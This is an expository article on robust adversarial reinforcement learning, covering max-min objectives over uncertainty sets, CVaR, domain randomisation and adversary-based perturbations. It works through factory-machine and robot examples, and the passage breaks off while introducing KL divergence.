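# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: training policies for the worst case in a fixed uncertainty set

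## What it means to train for the worst case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions, receiving numerical rewards, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. For physical tasks, much of this practice happens in a simulator because practising on real hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous, but no simulator matches the real system exactly. Robust reinforcement learning is one way to handle this mismatch. The designer specifies a set of environments that the real one might turn out to be, and trains the program for the worst of them. In the adversarial version, a second learner searches for the bad cases while the first one trains.

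### A machine with two speeds

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A factory machine is a simple example. Each morning the machine is in one of two *states*, working or broken. While it works, the operator can choose between two *actions*, running it fast or slow. A fast day earns a *reward* of 10, and a slow day earns 6. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A slow day never breaks the machine, a fast day breaks it with probability $p$, and a broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today.

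A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions from what has happened so far. It may use chance, and it may be as simple as "always fast". The discounted sum of all the rewards is the *return*. Since breakdowns are random, so is the return, and the usual aim is to make its average, the *expected return*, as large as possible. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, defines it by a sum that one can spell out day by day:

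$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma\, r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on day $t$, with today as day 0, and $P$ is the whole table of transition probabilities. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all possible runs when the operator follows $\pi$ and the machine behaves according to $P$.

The *value function* of a policy lists its expected return from each possible starting state. For the broken machine that is 0. For a working machine under "always fast", call it $V$. The operator earns 10 today, and with probability $1-p$ faces the same situation tomorrow, one day's discount further off:

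$$V = 10 + 0.9\,(1-p)\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{10}{0.1+0.9\,p}.$$

"Always slow" satisfies $V = 6 + 0.9V$, so its value is 60 for any $p$. When $p$ is 5%, "always fast" is better, with a value of about 69. The two policies have equal value when $p$ is about 7.4%.

### The max-min objective

So the choice depends on $p$, which the operator can only estimate. Suppose similar machines have run fast for a total of twenty days and broken down once. The estimate is then 5%, and the MDP with $p = 5\%$ is the *nominal model*, the single best guess at the environment. But one breakdown in twenty days would not be very surprising if the true probability were 1% or 9%.

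The *uncertainty set*, $\mathcal{P}$, is the collection of environments the policy should protect against. (Some papers call it the *ambiguity set*.) Suppose the operator puts five environments in it, with $p$ at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9%. The set's *radius* is the distance from the nominal model to the farthest members, which here is four percentage points. The expected returns are as follows.

| Chance that a fast day breaks the machine | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
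|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 91.7 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| Always slow | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Robust reinforcement learning in its standard form solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

Read aloud: find the policy whose lowest expected return, over all the environments in the set, is as high as possible. It is easiest to work from the right. $R(\pi,P)$ is one number for one policy in one environment, a single cell of the table. The expression $\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}$ holds the policy still, runs along its row through every environment in $\mathcal{P}$, and keeps the smallest number. That number is the policy's *worst-case value*: 55.2 for "always fast", 60 for "always slow". Then $\max_\pi$ compares policies by their worst-case values alone, and the winner is the *robust policy*. (Grand-Clément writes sup and inf in place of max and min, to cover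 sets in which no member attains the extreme.)

Here the robust policy is "always slow", although "always fast" does better in four of the five environments, including the nominal model. If the 5% estimate is right, the operator gives up about 9 units of return by using the robust policy. In exchange, the policy is guaranteed to achieve at least its worst-case value in every environment in the set, but not in environments outside it.

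The calculation uses no probabilities over the five environments. The minimum depends only on which environments are in the set. Removing the 9% column reverses the answer, because the worst case of "always fast" is then 61.3.

### Two other objectives on the same range

A designer who has a range of environments in hand need not take the minimum over it. *Domain randomisation* takes the average. As *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library with a benchmark, describes the method, it samples the simulator's parameters from fixed ranges at every episode, so that the policy meets many different dynamics during training. In robotics the parameters are typically things like mass, friction and actuator delay, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds sensor noise and outside disturbances to the list. Write $c$ for the *context*, the vector of such hidden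 parameters, and $P_c$ for the dynamics that go with it. The objective is then

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\left[R(\pi,P_c)\right].$$

The new term is $\rho$, a probability distribution over contexts, which the designer has to supply. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) calls it a prior over the simulator's parameters. With equal weights on the five environments, "always fast" averages 71.2 and wins easily. For the average to favour "always slow", the operator would have to put more than three quarters of the total weight on the 9% case, assuming the other four environments share the rest equally.

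Whether it is enough to train for average performance depends on the application. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) accepts this approach where good average performance in training is known to carry over to the real environment, or where someone can check that it does. It rejects the approach where safety or regulation demands good performance in environments that carry little weight in the average. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues expected a large fraction of policies trained on the average to fail in a different environment. That now looks too pessimistic. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes how domain randomisation enabled a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers and later, with randomisation ranges that widened as the policy improved, to handle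 a real Rubik's Cube. These successes are evidence about typical conditions, though, and don't settle the argument about rare ones.

Between the average and the minimum lies *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, a measure that also serves in finance. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, apply it to environments drawn uniformly from the uncertainty set. In the notation used here,

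$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\pi,P_c)\;\middle|\;R(\pi,P_c)\le q_\alpha(\pi)\right],$$

where $q_\alpha(\pi)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, the level that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the returns. In practice they sample contexts from the set, sort them by estimated return, and average the lowest fraction $\alpha$. For the machine with $\alpha = 0.6$, that means the three worst environments, where "always fast" averages 61.9 and still wins. With $\alpha = 0.4$ only two remain, the average drops to 58.3, and "always slow" takes over.

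At $\alpha = 1$ no environment drops out, and CVaR is the plain average over the set. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, only the very worst environments remain, and CVaR approaches the max-min objective. (With five equally likely environments it gets there early, at $\alpha = 0.2$.)

CVaR can also be written as a worst case over a set of weightings, which helps explain these limits. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an opponent may reweight the outcomes, but may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ the cap is 2.5, so the opponent can raise an environment's weight from 0.2 to 0.5, and does best by putting 0.5 on each of the two worst. The result is 58.3 again. At $\alpha = 1$ the opponent cannot change any weight. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the cap rises until the opponent can put all the weight on a single environment.

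The "cases" in CVaR can be environments, as above, or single runs, and the two are often confused. Even if the operator knew that $p$ was exactly 5%, some machines would break on the first day and others would last for months, and one could average the worst tenth of those runs. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines CVaR over runs, with an opponent whose total perturbation is limited over the whole run but not separately at each step. A policy can do well by one of these measures and badly by the other, so a reported CVaR means little unless the reader knows whether it averages over environments or runs.

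### The objective as a game

The expression $\max_\pi \min_P$ also describes a two-player game. In *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the decision maker first chooses a policy, then an adversary observes it and chooses the transition probabilities that minimise the reward. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. The adversary, which some authors call Nature, is a way of describing the minimum, so the formulation does not assume that the world is hostile.

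The order of moves matters because whoever moves second has more information. An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows the difference. An agent in a corridor chooses between two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and the agent returns to the corridor after either. The uncertainty set has two members, one with the reward always behind the left door and one with it always behind the right. If the adversary had to move first, the agent would know which door to take every time, for a return of 4.74 at a discount factor of 0.9. In the max-min game, the policy is chosen first. The agent's best policy is to pick the first door by coin toss, see what is behind it, and take the correct door from then on, for an expected return of 4.29.

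In the same example, a policy with memory can react each day to what it has seen, but the adversary in the basic formulation moves only once, before the first day, and cannot swap the rooms afterwards. A policy without memory would have to keep tossing its coin and would earn only 2.37. Other versions of the game let the adversary move at every step, which makes them different problems with different answers.

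### Where the idea came from

The maximin rule, which ranks decisions by their worst outcome, is older than reinforcement learning. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950 for making decisions without probabilities for the possible states of the world.

Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs to Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). They set up the max-min problem as a game and gave an algorithm for it, along with a Bayesian treatment that puts a prior on the unknown probabilities. Their uncertainty set was a polytope (a region with flat sides) fixed in advance. Iyengar later objected that they had not discussed how to construct it.

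Control engineers arrived at worst-case design differently. In $H_\infty$ control, the engineer treats model error as an unknown disturbance to the system and designs a controller that keeps the effect of disturbances small. If the controller holds the amplification from disturbance to error at or below some bound $g$, a theorem guarantees stability for every modelling error whose own amplification is less than $1/g$. These modelling errors form an uncertainty set of radius $1/g$, which the engineer specifies through $g$.

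In 2000 Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to learning. They trained an "actor" against a "disturber" that pushes on the system, and gave the actor extra reward for larger pushes, so that large pushes counted against the disturber. The task was to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. Both the robust controller and a standard one learned it with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. With a 3 kg weight and a friction coefficient of 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded. On the original pendulum, however, the standard controller needed fewer swings. As with the factory machine, the robust controller gave up some performance in the expected environment for protection in others, though one simulated pendulum with one changed setting is weak evidence for the method in general.

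Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2005), the journal version of the 2002 report, gave the theory a firm basis. Both lines of work, which began independently, sought robust policies because optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and in many problems the estimates of those probabilities are poor. They showed how to solve the max-min problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, for sets that can be built from data.

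Neural networks led people to take on problems with too many states to go through one by one, such as controlling a simulated walking robot. Pinto and colleagues returned to the control engineers' idea of treating model error as an extra force, and made the adversary a second neural network that learns where and when to push. The adversary's strength plays the role of $\alpha$ in CVaR, since giving it more force makes the policy train for a lower percentile of outcomes. At zero force the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and an adversary with too much force can stop the robot from doing the task at all.

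## Why the uncertainty set must be fixed before training

Xie and colleagues write that robust reinforcement learning methods are generally designed for a single uncertainty set "that must be specified at train time". This requirement follows from the max-min objective and from what an ordinary training run produces.

### The argument

The inner part of the objective, $\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$, is the smallest value of $R(\pi,P)$ over the environments in $\mathcal{P}$, so it is undefined until we specify which environments $\mathcal{P}$ contains. Unlike a learning rate, which affects how quickly training reaches an answer, the set determines what the answer is.

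The designer cannot leave the set blank and fill it in at the end, because the program uses it at every update. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, offer a recent example. Their set contains all transition probabilities $p$ whose Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal model $\hat p$ is at most $\epsilon$. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $V(s')$ is the value of landing in the next state $s'$, the worst-case average over the set is

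$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\;=\;\sup_{\beta>0}\ \Bigl(-\beta\,\epsilon-\beta\,\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}\Bigr).$$

The right-hand side is convenient because it needs samples only from the nominal model. A smaller $\beta$ gives bad next states more weight in the average. But the radius $\epsilon$ still enters every target used to train the value network. The algorithm takes $\epsilon$ as an input, along with a second budget that limits how far training may increase the weight on the harder simulators in an ensemble.

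The best policy depends on the uncertainty set. If one policy were best for every set, the designer would not need to choose a set. Xie and colleagues give an example from robotics in which a robot arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes and can only learn the peg's size by trial and error. The nearer box takes only small pegs, while the farther one takes all sizes. The arm should use the nearer box if the set contains only small pegs, but the farther one if the set also includes a large peg.

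An ordinary training run produces one network, which takes a state and outputs an action. The uncertainty set affects the network's weights but is not one of its inputs, so the trained network cannot be given a new set and adapt its policy to it. The designer therefore has to choose the set before training and retrain if it changes. Xie and colleagues point out that this repeated optimisation can require a lot of computation.

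This last premise describes common practice, but it has exceptions. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) trains an agent only in the nominal environment and keeps the environment model that the agent learned. At deployment, without retraining any network, a planner uses this model to look several steps ahead before each action. At each predicted step, it shifts the next state, within a chosen radius, in the direction that most lowers that state's estimated value. It then picks the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions. In simulations of a hopping leg and a reaching arm, this reduced the loss of return when the experimenters changed masses, friction, damping or gearing.

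A designer who stores a model as well as a policy can choose the set after training the networks, but must still choose a radius before the planner can act. When the hopping robot's torso mass was changed, performance was stable for radii from 0.045 to 0.075 and fell at 0.12. The planner's pessimistic estimates use values that the agent learned in the nominal environment, not worst-case values, and Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee.

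### The machine and its switch point

The factory machine from the previous section shows all the premises at work. Rounder rewards make the arithmetic easier: a fast day now earns 2 and a slow day earns 1, while $p$ is still the chance that a fast day breaks the machine and the discount factor is still 0.9. The two values are

$$V_{\text{fast}}(p)=\frac{2}{1-0.9\,(1-p)},\qquad V_{\text{slow}}=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10.$$

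They are equal when the first denominator is 0.2, so $0.9\,p=0.1$ and $p\approx0.111$. Fast is better below this value and slow is better above it.

| Chance that a fast day breaks the machine | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 18.35 | 13.79 | 10.53 | 10 | 8.51 |
| Always slow | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Alternating between the speeds, or tossing a coin each morning, would not raise the worst-case value. Any policy that ever runs the machine fast earns less as $p$ increases, so the largest $p$ in the set is always the worst case, and the robust policy is whichever is best there. Memory doesn't help either, unlike in the corridor with two doors. While the machine works, the operator has learned only that it has not broken yet, and once it breaks there is nothing left to decide. The operator faces the same choice every morning the machine works,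 so one of the two constant policies is always among the best.

Two engineers might agree that the best estimate of $p$ is 0.05 but disagree about how wrong it could be. The first includes every $p$ up to 0.10 in the set. The worst case of "always fast" is then 10.53, which is above 10, so the robust policy is fast. The second includes every $p$ up to 0.15, which lowers the worst case of "always fast" to 8.51, so the robust policy is slow.

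Their training runs differ even in single updates. Suppose that partway through training, both programs estimate the value of a working machine at 10. A fast day is then worth $2+0.9\times0.90\times10=10.1$ for the first engineer and $2+0.9\times0.85\times10=9.65$ for the second. A slow day is worth $1+0.9\times10=10$ for both. The first program therefore moves towards running fast and the second towards running slow, although they share the same estimate and nominal model.

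When training ends, each engineer has a policy with a single entry, either "if working, run fast" or "if working, run slow". Neither policy includes the number 0.111, so if the first engineer later hears that $p$ might be as high as 0.15, she can't tell from the stored entry whether to change it. In this example she can recompute the answer from the formula in seconds. A walking robot has no such formula, so recomputing requires another training run.

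The example also shows that the set doesn't always need to be exact. Every upper limit below 0.111 gives one policy, and every limit above it gives another, so an engineer who wants only the right action needs only to set the limit on the correct side of 0.111. The guaranteed return of a fast policy, however, changes with every change in the limit. And where the action is continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the best policy may also change slightly with every change in the set.

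### What the guarantee covers

Let $\pi^*$ be the robust policy for a set $\mathcal{P}$ and $z$ its worst-case value. The guarantee is

$$R(\pi^*,P)\ge z\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{P},$$

and it lapses even for an environment just outside the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes the condition explicit. It assumes, for each state and action, a known bound on the distance between the estimated and the true transition probabilities. Given the bound, the robust value is a lower bound on the true value. If the assumed bound is too small, that conclusion no longer follows.

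When the set comes from random data, one can attach a probability to the guarantee. In an exercise in his lecture notes, Grand-Clément asks the reader to show that

$$\mathbb{P}\left(R(\pi^*,P^0)\ge z\right)\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}\left(P^0\in\mathcal{P}\right),$$

where $P^0$ is the true environment. The proof takes one line: whenever $P^0$ is in the set, its return is at least the minimum over the set, which is $z$. If a way of building sets from data (the subject of the next section) captures the truth 95% of the time, the floor holds at least 95% of the time. Better training cannot raise that figure, because it depends entirely on the set. It is only a lower bound, since a policy may clear the floor outside the set by luck. "Always slow" earns its 10 even at $p=0.5$, for instance, although the second engineer's set stops at 0.15.

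The guarantee also applies only to expected return. At $p=0.10$ the fast policy has an expected return of 10.53, but 47% of machines break within the first six days and return less than 9.4. Someone who cares about how a single machine performs needs a different objective, such as CVaR over runs.

### When the set is too small or too large

Suppose the first engineer is wrong and $p$ is really 0.15. The fast policy earns 8.51, about 2 below its guaranteed 10.53 and about 1.5 below what the slow policy would have earned. Training correctly solved the problem for $p$ up to 0.10, but the machine's true $p$ was outside that range.

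Suppose instead that the second engineer was too cautious and $p$ is really 0.05. The slow policy earns exactly its guaranteed 10, but the fast one would have earned 13.79. The oversized set therefore reduces earnings by 3.79 per machine, even though no guarantee fails.

In this example, excess caution loses more reward than excess confidence, but that result depends on the example's rewards and isn't a general rule. The comparison would be very different if a breakdown could injure someone.

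The first engineer's error is also easier to discover than the second's. At $p=0.15$ a machine that runs fast lasts between six and seven days on average. The first engineer expected at least ten, so anyone checking the records would notice the error after a few machines. The second engineer's policy runs machines slow, and a slow machine never breaks, whatever $p$ is. The policy therefore produces no evidence about $p$, and the engineer could go on giving up 3.79 indefinitely without anyone noticing.

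Both errors also occur with neural policies. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test on a simulated hopping robot. The policy trains on a model learned from recorded runs, and an opponent may alter that model within a radius. The experimenters tried radii from 1 to 50 and added noise at three levels during testing. A small radius was enough at the lowest noise level. At four times that noise, a radius of 1 was too small to cover the mismatch, but a radius of 20 or 50 restored performance. The best radius depended on the test noise, which a designer would have to guess before training.

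An oversized set need not reduce nominal performance much, however. In a coordination task for several agents, *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) compares a non-robust method with versions trained at several radii. The average return in the nominal environment fell from 0.366 without robust training to between 0.33 and 0.35 with it. Every robust version did better than the non-robust one under a large shift in the dynamics, though increasing the radius past a moderate level gave diminishing gains. The drop in nominal return looks small, but it is hard to estimate from three training runs per setting. At a radius of 0.1, the mean return was 0.349 with a reported spread of ±0.236, many times larger than the drop.

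### Whether an adversary removes the need for a set

The method of Pinto and colleagues seems to avoid the need to fix the uncertainty set before training. A robot that learned to walk on carpet may have to walk on ice or with a heavier body, and they called it infeasible to consider explicitly every parameter that might differ between training and test. Their method uses an adversary's pushes to represent all these differences at once, so it doesn't need a list of them.

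It is true that nobody has to write down a range of masses or friction coefficients. But somebody has to decide what the adversary may do. Pinto and colleagues had it push at locations chosen in advance: the foot of the hopping robot, both feet of the two-legged walker, the torso and both feet of the half-cheetah (a flat, two-legged running robot), and the centre of the swimmer. They also set the size of the force it could use. These choices define an uncertainty set. Write $\nu$ for the adversary's policy, which chooses a force in each state, and $F$ for the largest force allowed. Once $\nu$ is fixed, the protagonist faces an ordinary environment with altered dynamics $P_\nu$. The set is then

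$$\mathcal{P}_F=\left\{P_\nu:\ \lVert\nu(s)\rVert\le F\ \text{for every state } s\right\},\qquad P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=P\left(s'\mid s,a,\nu(s)\right).$$

The adversary can search only this set for the worst member, and a larger $F$ gives a larger set. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, also states that the support and scope of the adversary's actions define the level of perturbation in the corresponding uncertainty set. Adversaries that tamper with the protagonist's actions instead of pushing its body are limited in the same way. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, the adversary may change each component of an action by at most $\epsilon$, which the designer chooses.

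In an adversarial version of the machine problem, the nominal $p$ is 0.05 and an adversary can add up to $b$ to it on any fast day. The adversary learns to add the full amount every time, so whoever sets the budget $b$ also decides which policy training produces. A budget of 0.05 reproduces the first engineer's worst case and yields the fast policy, while a budget of 0.10 reproduces the second engineer's and yields the slow one. The switch occurs at $b=0.061$.

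The adversary does change how the designer states the set, which becomes a limit on force. A force on the foot can stand in for ice, a slope, or a combination that nobody thought to list. But a force limit is harder to check against what is known about the real robot. An engineer can compare "up to 0.10" with maintenance records, but cannot easily tell which robots a limit of 5 newtons covers. For example, a torso 1 kg heavier than the simulated one behaves roughly as if it were pushed down with 9.8 newtons while it stands still, and with more when it lands from a jump. An adversary limited to 5 newtons cannot imitate that, however well it learns, and one that touches only the foot generally cannot imitate it exactly at any strength.

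Adversarial training can also protect a policy against changes outside the uncertainty set. When Pinto and colleagues changed the mass of a hopping robot's torso, the policy trained against pushes on the robot's foot coped better than the ordinary one. This is an experimental finding about one robot, and the max-min objective does not guarantee it.

### Why not take the largest set

Because a set that is too small voids the guarantee, the designer might include every possible value, which for the machine means every $p$ from 0 to 1. The robust policy is then slow, with a guaranteed 10 whatever $p$ is. But if $p$ is really 0.01, the operator earns 10 instead of 18.35, and even a study proving that $p$ is small would not change the policy unless the designer also changed the set.

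The machine example is mild because the operator has a safe option. Suppose instead that slow days can also break the machine, with a probability $q$ that, like $p$, could be anything up to 1. In the worst environment in this set, the machine breaks tonight whatever the operator does. Only today's reward counts, so the robust policy is to run fast, with a guaranteed return of 2. If $p$ is actually 0.15 and $q$ is 0, this policy has a return of 8.51, while running slow has a return of 10. Adding environments to make the policy safer has led the operator to choose the riskier option, because the robust policy is now chosen for an environment where a breakdown is unavoidable.

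Xie and colleagues warn that a policy for a large set can be so conservative that it underperforms in every environment. The coin toss in the corridor is a small example, since it isn't the best policy for either arrangement of the rooms. In their experiments, policies trained on the full range of conditions generally did worse, even in the worst case of smaller test sets, than policies given information about which smaller set applied. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes the limit of this conservatism as a trivial policy that gives every action the same probability in every state. The policy for the machine ends up as "always fast" instead, but only because today's rewards are known. If the set also contained environments in which the fast and slow buttons were swapped, a coin toss would be the best policy.

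For sets based on KL divergence, one can calculate the radius at which the set becomes too large to be meaningful. Moving all the probability onto one outcome with nominal probability $\hat p$ requires a divergence of $\log(1/\hat p)$. Once the radius reaches this value for the least likely possible outcome in the model, the adversary can make any possible outcome certain. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) finds that the robust problem then reduces to a "worst-path problem". For the machine with a nominal $p$ of 0.05, this happens at $\log 20$, or about 3. From there on, changing the estimate from 0.05 to 0.5 would make no difference, and the nominal model only determines which outcomes are impossible. If the model gives the machine no chance of breaking on a slow day, no finite KL radius can change that, and the robust policy still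 runs the machine slowly.

A useful uncertainty set contains more than the nominal model but not every imaginable environment, and the max-min objective cannot determine where to set the limits. Adding environments to a set can lower a policy's worst-case value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A program that chose the set to maximise the guaranteed return would therefore keep only the environment with the highest achievable return. For the machine, it would choose $p=0$ and report a guaranteed return of 20. The limits have to come from outside the optimisation, from measurements of the real system or a judgement about which failures are worth giving up some return to avoid.

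## Writing down the set: what may vary and by how much

To write down an uncertainty set, a designer has to decide which part of the problem may change, how to measure a change, and how large a change to allow (the radius). Data can help the designer choose the radius. The other two decisions depend on what the designer knows about the system, and a mistake in either can exclude conditions that cause failure, no matter how large the radius is.

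### Where the perturbation enters

The simplest set gives a range for each physical quantity that the simulator takes as an input. If $c$ is the context, with entries such as mass and friction, the set is a box:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{box}}=\left\{P_c:\ c_i^{\min}\le c_i\le c_i^{\max}\ \text{for every } i\right\}.$$

For a hopping robot, the designer might allow a torso mass between 3 and 5 kg and a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1. An engineer can check such ranges with a scale or a data sheet. Each robot in the set keeps the same mass in every state, so none is heavy in the air and light on landing. But a set defined this way can only include effects for which the simulator has a parameter. If the simulator treats the legs as rigid, no combination of mass and friction makes them bend.

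The box also includes its corners, such as the heaviest torso on the most slippery floor, even if the two never occur together. Other shapes can exclude the corners. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, write the parameters as a nominal vector plus a perturbation and can limit the perturbation's overall length to do this.

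A designer who cannot name the source of the error can put the set around the transition probabilities themselves:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\left\{p:\ D(p,\hat p_{s,a})\le\rho\right\}.$$

Here $\hat p_{s,a}$ is the nominal model's distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$, $D$ is a distance measure, and $\rho$ is the radius. If $D$ is the plain difference between probabilities and the factory machine's nominal $p$ is 0.05, a radius of 0.05 allows every $p$ from 0 to 0.10. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) adds a second ball, with its own radius, around the reward distribution. This second ball would cover a fast day that earns less than expected.

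Such a ball can include a bending leg that no one anticipated, as long as the bending changes the next-state distribution by less than $\rho$. These sets usually let the adversary choose separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity that makes exact computation possible. The drawback is that they therefore also contain environments that no single physical cause could produce, such as one where a robot is heavy when it stands on its left foot and light when it stands on its right.

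Pinto and colleagues define the set in a third way, by limiting the adversary's force, as described in the previous section. Forces can differ from state to state, so they suit gusts, bumps and unexpected contacts. They are less good at imitating a changed parameter, as with the heavier torso. Suppose a motor pushes a cart of mass $m$ with force $u$ on a flat, frictionless track, so the cart accelerates at $u/m$. If the real mass is $2m$, the acceleration is $u/(2m)$, just as if an opposing force of $u/2$ acted on the original cart. An adversary limited to 5 newtons can therefore imitate the heavier cart only while the motor pushes with 10 newtons or less.

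Perturbations can also enter through the protagonist's actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two versions, partly because they found it unclear how anyone would obtain a set of transition probabilities in practice. In the *probabilistic* version, the adversary takes over completely with probability $\alpha$ at each step (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in CVaR). The resulting mixture of the protagonist's policy $\pi$ and the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ is

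$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

In the *noisy* version, the adversary interferes at every step, and the system executes a blend of the two actions:

$$a^{\text{executed}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant interfering force, which could also represent extra weight. The probabilistic version always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but the noisy version may need a policy that does.

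On the cart, the noisy version imitates an increase in mass better than a decrease. Let actions run from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). If the cart's mass doubles, each action has half its usual effect. With $\alpha=0.25$, the adversary can imitate this by choosing $\bar a=-a$, which makes the executed action $0.75a-0.25a=0.5a$. Unlike the 5-newton force, this works at any throttle. If the mass halves, an action of 1 has the effect that an action of 2 would have on the original cart, and no blend of permitted actions reaches 2. With $\alpha=0.25$, the adversary can imitate the lighter cart only for actions up to 0.2 in either direction. This set therefore gives little protection against a robot losing weight, perhaps as it burns fuel.

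An adversary that interferes with actions cannot represent some errors. Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version is a special case of a robust MDP. Its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the effects of the protagonist's action and those of some other available action. On the factory machine, the adversary can replace a fast day with a slow one, but it cannot make a fast day more likely to break the machine. With a nominal $p$ of 0.05, the robust policy is "always fast" for every $\alpha$ below 1, even if $p$ is really 0.15 and "always slow" would earn more.

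Finally, the adversary may change what the protagonist observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a set $B(s)$ of readings that the protagonist might receive when the true state is $s$. If $\nu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing a reading, then

$$\nu(s_t)\in B(s_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

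The policy acts on the false reading, but the next state depends on the true state and the action. For example, suppose a car plans its route with GPS. If $B(s)$, the set of possible readings in state $s$, contains every position within three metres of the true one, a policy that passes two metres from a wall may hit it.

This set suits sensor errors, but not changes in the car itself, such as weaker brakes. A false reading can only make the protagonist take an action it would have taken in another state, so a policy that acts the same way in every state is immune, however large $B(s)$ is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a three-state example in which the ordinary optimal policy earns nothing under the worst misreadings, while a policy that acts at random earns as much as it would without them. They also prove that sometimes no policy is best from every starting state, so the designer may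 have to decide which starting states matter most. Their analysis assumes that $\nu$ never changes, so that the same true state always produces the same misreading, and a sensor that drifts over time would need a different model.

### Whether the adversary chooses once or at every step

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui call uncertainty stationary if the adversary chooses from the set once, and time-varying if it may choose again at every step. A robot's mass is an example of the first, and wind is an example of the second. A time-varying adversary can also make the same choice at every step, so the worst-case value is never higher than in the stationary case.

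The difference can be large. In the corridor with two doors, the best expected return falls from 4.29 to 2.37 if the adversary can rearrange the rooms before every choice, because the agent then learns nothing from what it finds. There is no difference for the machine, since the largest $p$ in the set is the worst choice every day. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that there is also no difference in discounted problems without an end date, provided that the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. The corridor doesn't meet that condition because the reward is always behind exactly one of the doors.

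The adversary normally chooses a physical parameter once, but chooses forces, actions and observations at every step. Quantities that change slowly, such as the wear on a joint, fall in between. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sorts adversaries more finely, by the information they may use. A history-dependent adversary can react to everything that has happened so far, a Markov one only to the current state and time, and a time-homogeneous one only to the current state.

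Nilim and El Ghaoui found that an uncertainty set is much easier to estimate from data when the probabilities stay constant, but that the problem is much easier to solve when they vary over time. They therefore estimate the set as if the probabilities were constant and then solve the time-varying problem, which gives a safe answer that may be pessimistic.

### How to measure the distance

A ball around the nominal distribution $\hat p$ needs a measure of distance. *Total variation* is the easiest to interpret. It is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

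$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,\hat p)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\left|\,p(s')-\hat p(s')\,\right|.$$

With only two outcomes, as for the machine, this is the plain difference between the two failure probabilities.

KL divergence, which the previous section introduced, weighs changes in proportion:

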